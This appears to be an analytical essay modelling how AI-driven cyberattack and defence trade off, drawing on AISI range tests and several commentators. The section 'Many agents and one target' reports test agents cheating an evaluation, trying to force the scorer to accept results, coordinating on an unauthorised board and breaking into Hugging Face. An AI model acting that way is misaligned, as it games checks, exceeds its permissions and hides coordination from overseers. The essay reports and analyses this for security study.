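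A smooth curve of this kind could fit the larger-force rule just as well as something close to proportional odds, because the average over many tasks can rise smoothly even if each task has a sharp threshold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers the explanation that each task needs some minimum amount of compute, and a larger budget brings another group of tasks within reach. About 8% of the short tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million.

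An attacker that knew each network's threshold could concentrate its compute on the networks with the lowest thresholds, using just enough to win each one. If the outcome on each network instead depended on separate chance, the attacker would do better to spread its compute.

The experiments also test only part of the winning rule, which gives the attacker's chance of success for every combination of attack and defence. AISI varied the attacker's tokens but kept each network the same, so the results show only how that chance changes with attack at a fixed level of defence, which nobody has measured in tokens.

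Suppose an attacker won 30% of its runs with 100 million tokens and 50% with 200 million (both results are invented). If a 50% chance of winning means the two forces are equal, the defence is equivalent to 200 million tokens. The ratio form, with a decisiveness of about 1.2, and the difference form fit both results equally well, so these results don't show which form is right. But if the defender then doubled its defence and the attacker still used 200 million tokens, the attacker's chance of winning would fall to 30% under the ratio form and 16% under the difference form.

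AISI's estimates for tasks of different lengths come closest to testing different levels of defence. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed at the same rate on tasks of about 14 hours. A defender that made a break-in take seven times as much work might therefore force the attacker to use twenty times as many tokens. But these hours measure the attacker's work, and the estimates don't cover the resources a defender would need to add them.

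A better experiment would test several levels of defence against several attack budgets, and could check whether doubling both sides' spending leaves the odds unchanged. At $168 each, a hundred runs would cost $16,800. Building the networks would probably cost more, since AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

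### Whether anyone was defending

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for triggering alerts. AISI describes its first two ranges as small and undefended. Bowley (2026) raises the same objection in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* and adds that the model started inside the network.

Zero Energy had stronger controls, including automated protection on its machines, but no security team to respond to incidents. AISI had also switched off one Windows protection that did not work properly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services earlier than intended. A senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results provide no evidence that a model could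 evade a capable security team.

Other testers have used different targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation by the security firm Irregular, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52% of evasion tests, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Its attacks on fully hardened targets failed, which seems to conflict with AISI's result three months later. Irregular and AISI may mean different things by "hardened", and the router mistake made AISI's range easier. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos gained full control when the consulting firm Booz Allen set several models against a defended network.

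If the chance of evading detection is still near one half, luck may matter more on a monitored network than the perfect scores on Zero Energy suggest.

None of this is enough to choose a rule for the compute example, but the defenders can still choose a plan that does reasonably well under both rules. The compromise plan below draws each front's amount uniformly at random between 0.3 and 1.7 times the average, as in the earlier comparison of plans.

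| Defence, at ρ = 4 | Loss under proportional odds | Loss under the larger-force rule |
|---|---|---|
| Even and known | 20% | 25% |
| Randomised | 27% | 12.5% |
| Compromise | 23% | 15% |

Defenders who can choose only between the first two plans should randomise if they think the larger-force rule is at least 37% likely. The compromise limits their loss to 23% under either rule, as long as the attacker cannot see the amounts.

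### The argument for outspending attackers

In April 2026 the software writer Drew Breunig drew a much stronger conclusion from AISI's first results. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) argues that to secure a system, its owner must "spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them". An exploit is a way to break in using a software flaw. Breunig puts the cost of AISI's attempts with Mythos Preview at $12,500 each and notes that the models were still making progress when they reached the token limit. If more spending keeps producing exploits, the side that spends more should win.

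That is the larger-force rule, but the title's comparison to proof of work fits proportional odds. Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies use proof of work to decide who adds the next block of transactions, and a participant's chance of winning a block equals its share of the total computing power. Breunig also calls the search for exploits a "low temperature lottery".

Taken literally, the argument requires defenders to have a larger advantage than it first appears to. In the compute example, the defenders have four times as much compute as the attacker. But if they divide it evenly among the 30 networks and the attacker knows this, the attacker can still exceed the defenders' compute on seven networks. To be sure of winning on every network, the defenders would still need the 900 units calculated earlier.

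Breunig argues that the defenders may need far less, because the market value of an exploit limits what attackers will pay for one. If breaking into a network is worth at most 5 units to the attacker, 5 units on each front make every attack unprofitable. The defenders then need 150 units in total, only slightly more than they have.

The programmer who blogs as antirez rejects the comparison with proof of work. He argues that better models and faster access to them will decide who wins, rather than the number of processors. His example is a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that involves two separate mistakes. He found that weak models sometimes flag one of the mistakes but fail to identify how the two combine into a problem. If he is right, extra tokens cannot make up for a weak model, and a single factor for effectiveness is too simple, because a weaker model would be worth a fraction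 of a stronger one on some fronts and nothing on others.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy and the plateau that McFadyen and colleagues found are both consistent with this view. The plateau also weakens the claim that more spending always produces more progress. But their measurements stop at 100 million tokens, and they caution that a plateau may reflect the test set-up rather than a limit on the model.

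Besides searching for exploits, a defender can make design choices that keep working without further compute. Zero Energy's protections, for example, included a dedicated workstation for administrators and encrypted internal traffic. Such choices resemble the fixed head start that Vu and Loiseau add to one side's force. If they added another 4 units to the defender's force on each front, the expected loss under proportional odds would fall from 20% to 11%.

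### What happens as both sides invest more

A defender can repair the flaws it finds, and a program may contain a limited number of them, so the search for flaws may eventually end, whereas Breunig treats it as endless. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, use simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws to study how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. In both models, growing investment helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or "OD-scaling".

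A small original calculation, not theirs, shows how this can happen in software. A program has ten flaws, and each side searches for them independently. A search with investment $a$ finds any given flaw with probability $1-e^{-a/100}$. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed. With the defender investing four times as much, the attacker's chance is

$$1-\left[1-\left(1-e^{-a/100}\right)e^{-4a/100}\right]^{10}.$$

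| Attacker's and defender's investment | Attacker finds a given flaw | Defender finds a given flaw | Attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 5 and 20 | 5% | 18% | 33% |
| 25 and 100 | 22% | 63% | 57% |
| 100 and 400 | 63% | 98% | 11% |
| 200 and 800 | 86% | 99.97% | 0.3% |

At first, neither side finds many flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker flaws the defender hasn't found. Later, the defender finds nearly all the flaws and leaves the attacker almost none to use.

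The defender advantage is 4 in every row, but the attacker's chance ranges from under 1% to 57%. The power formula would give the same chance in all five rows. If AI makes searching easier for both sides, the defenders cannot tell from their 80% share alone whether they are becoming safer.

The calculation assumes that every repair reaches every copy of the program before the attacker uses the flaw, but organisations can take days or weeks to install updates. The National Cyber Security Centre now urges them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. New code also brings new flaws, so a defender that stops searching after one thorough effort could return to an earlier row of the table.

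### Many agents and one target

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated the hack, which lasted several days, through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board joined the attack.

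The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. According to Greenblatt's summary, they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the results. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The case shows that many agents can pool their efforts without a human organiser, which matters most under the larger-force rule. Against a defence of 4 units per front, thirty attackers with 1 unit each win nothing if they act separately, but can win seven fronts if they pool their units. Under proportional odds, pooling doesn't change the expected loss as long as both sides spread evenly. Under the larger-force rule, a defender that treats its opponents as many separate small attackers could therefore badly underestimate them.

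The concentration of 700 agents on one company is not evidence for the larger-force rule, because these agents had a specific goal, and an attacker with one particular target should concentrate on it under any winning rule. The number of agents does not show how much compute they used on Hugging Face, or how much the defence used. A single successful attack also does not show how often similar attacks fail. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study the agents' behaviour, but the attack was not an experiment on how force affects the chance of winning.

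### Assumptions that could overturn the numbers

A soldier can guard only one hill at a time, but the results of computing can often be copied. A repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. Breunig argues this about open-source software, where many companies can share the cost of finding flaws. An exploit is just as easy to reuse, and he notes that attackers also spend more on shared programs.

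The next table shows the extreme cases, in which all 30 networks run the same software and each side can reuse either all or none of its work.

| Who can reuse work on every front | Proportional odds | Larger force, best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 20% lost | 12.5% lost |
| Defenders only | 0.8% lost | Nothing lost |
| Attacker only | 88% lost | About 90% lost |
| Both sides | All lost, with a 20% chance | Nothing lost |

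When both sides can reuse their work, the 30 fronts become one. Under the larger-force rule, the defenders then lose nothing because their total is larger. Under proportional odds, their expected loss stays at 20%, but they lose either everything or nothing. The assumption about reuse has a larger effect than any other here, and it can favour either side.

The calculation also assumes that neither side moves resources once the conflict has started. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 43, so an alert defender might have time to respond. If the attacker divided its 30 units among seven networks and the defenders could move all 120 of their units to those networks in time, they would have about 17 units on each against the attacker's 4, and would lose nothing under the larger-force rule.

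An attacker can also adapt by probing many networks with a few tokens each, abandoning the difficult ones and spending the rest of its tokens where it is making progress. If probing revealed how much a randomised defence had allocated to each network, then under the larger-force rule the attacker in the compute example would take the 15 weakest networks, and the loss would rise from 12.5% to 50%.

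Adding up the losses makes sense only if each network matters separately. If any one breach exposed a secret that all 30 companies shared, the defenders would care about their chance of keeping every network secure. With an advantage of 4, that chance is 6.7% under the larger-force rule if each side has to meet its budget only on average. It is about 0.1% under proportional odds with independent fronts.
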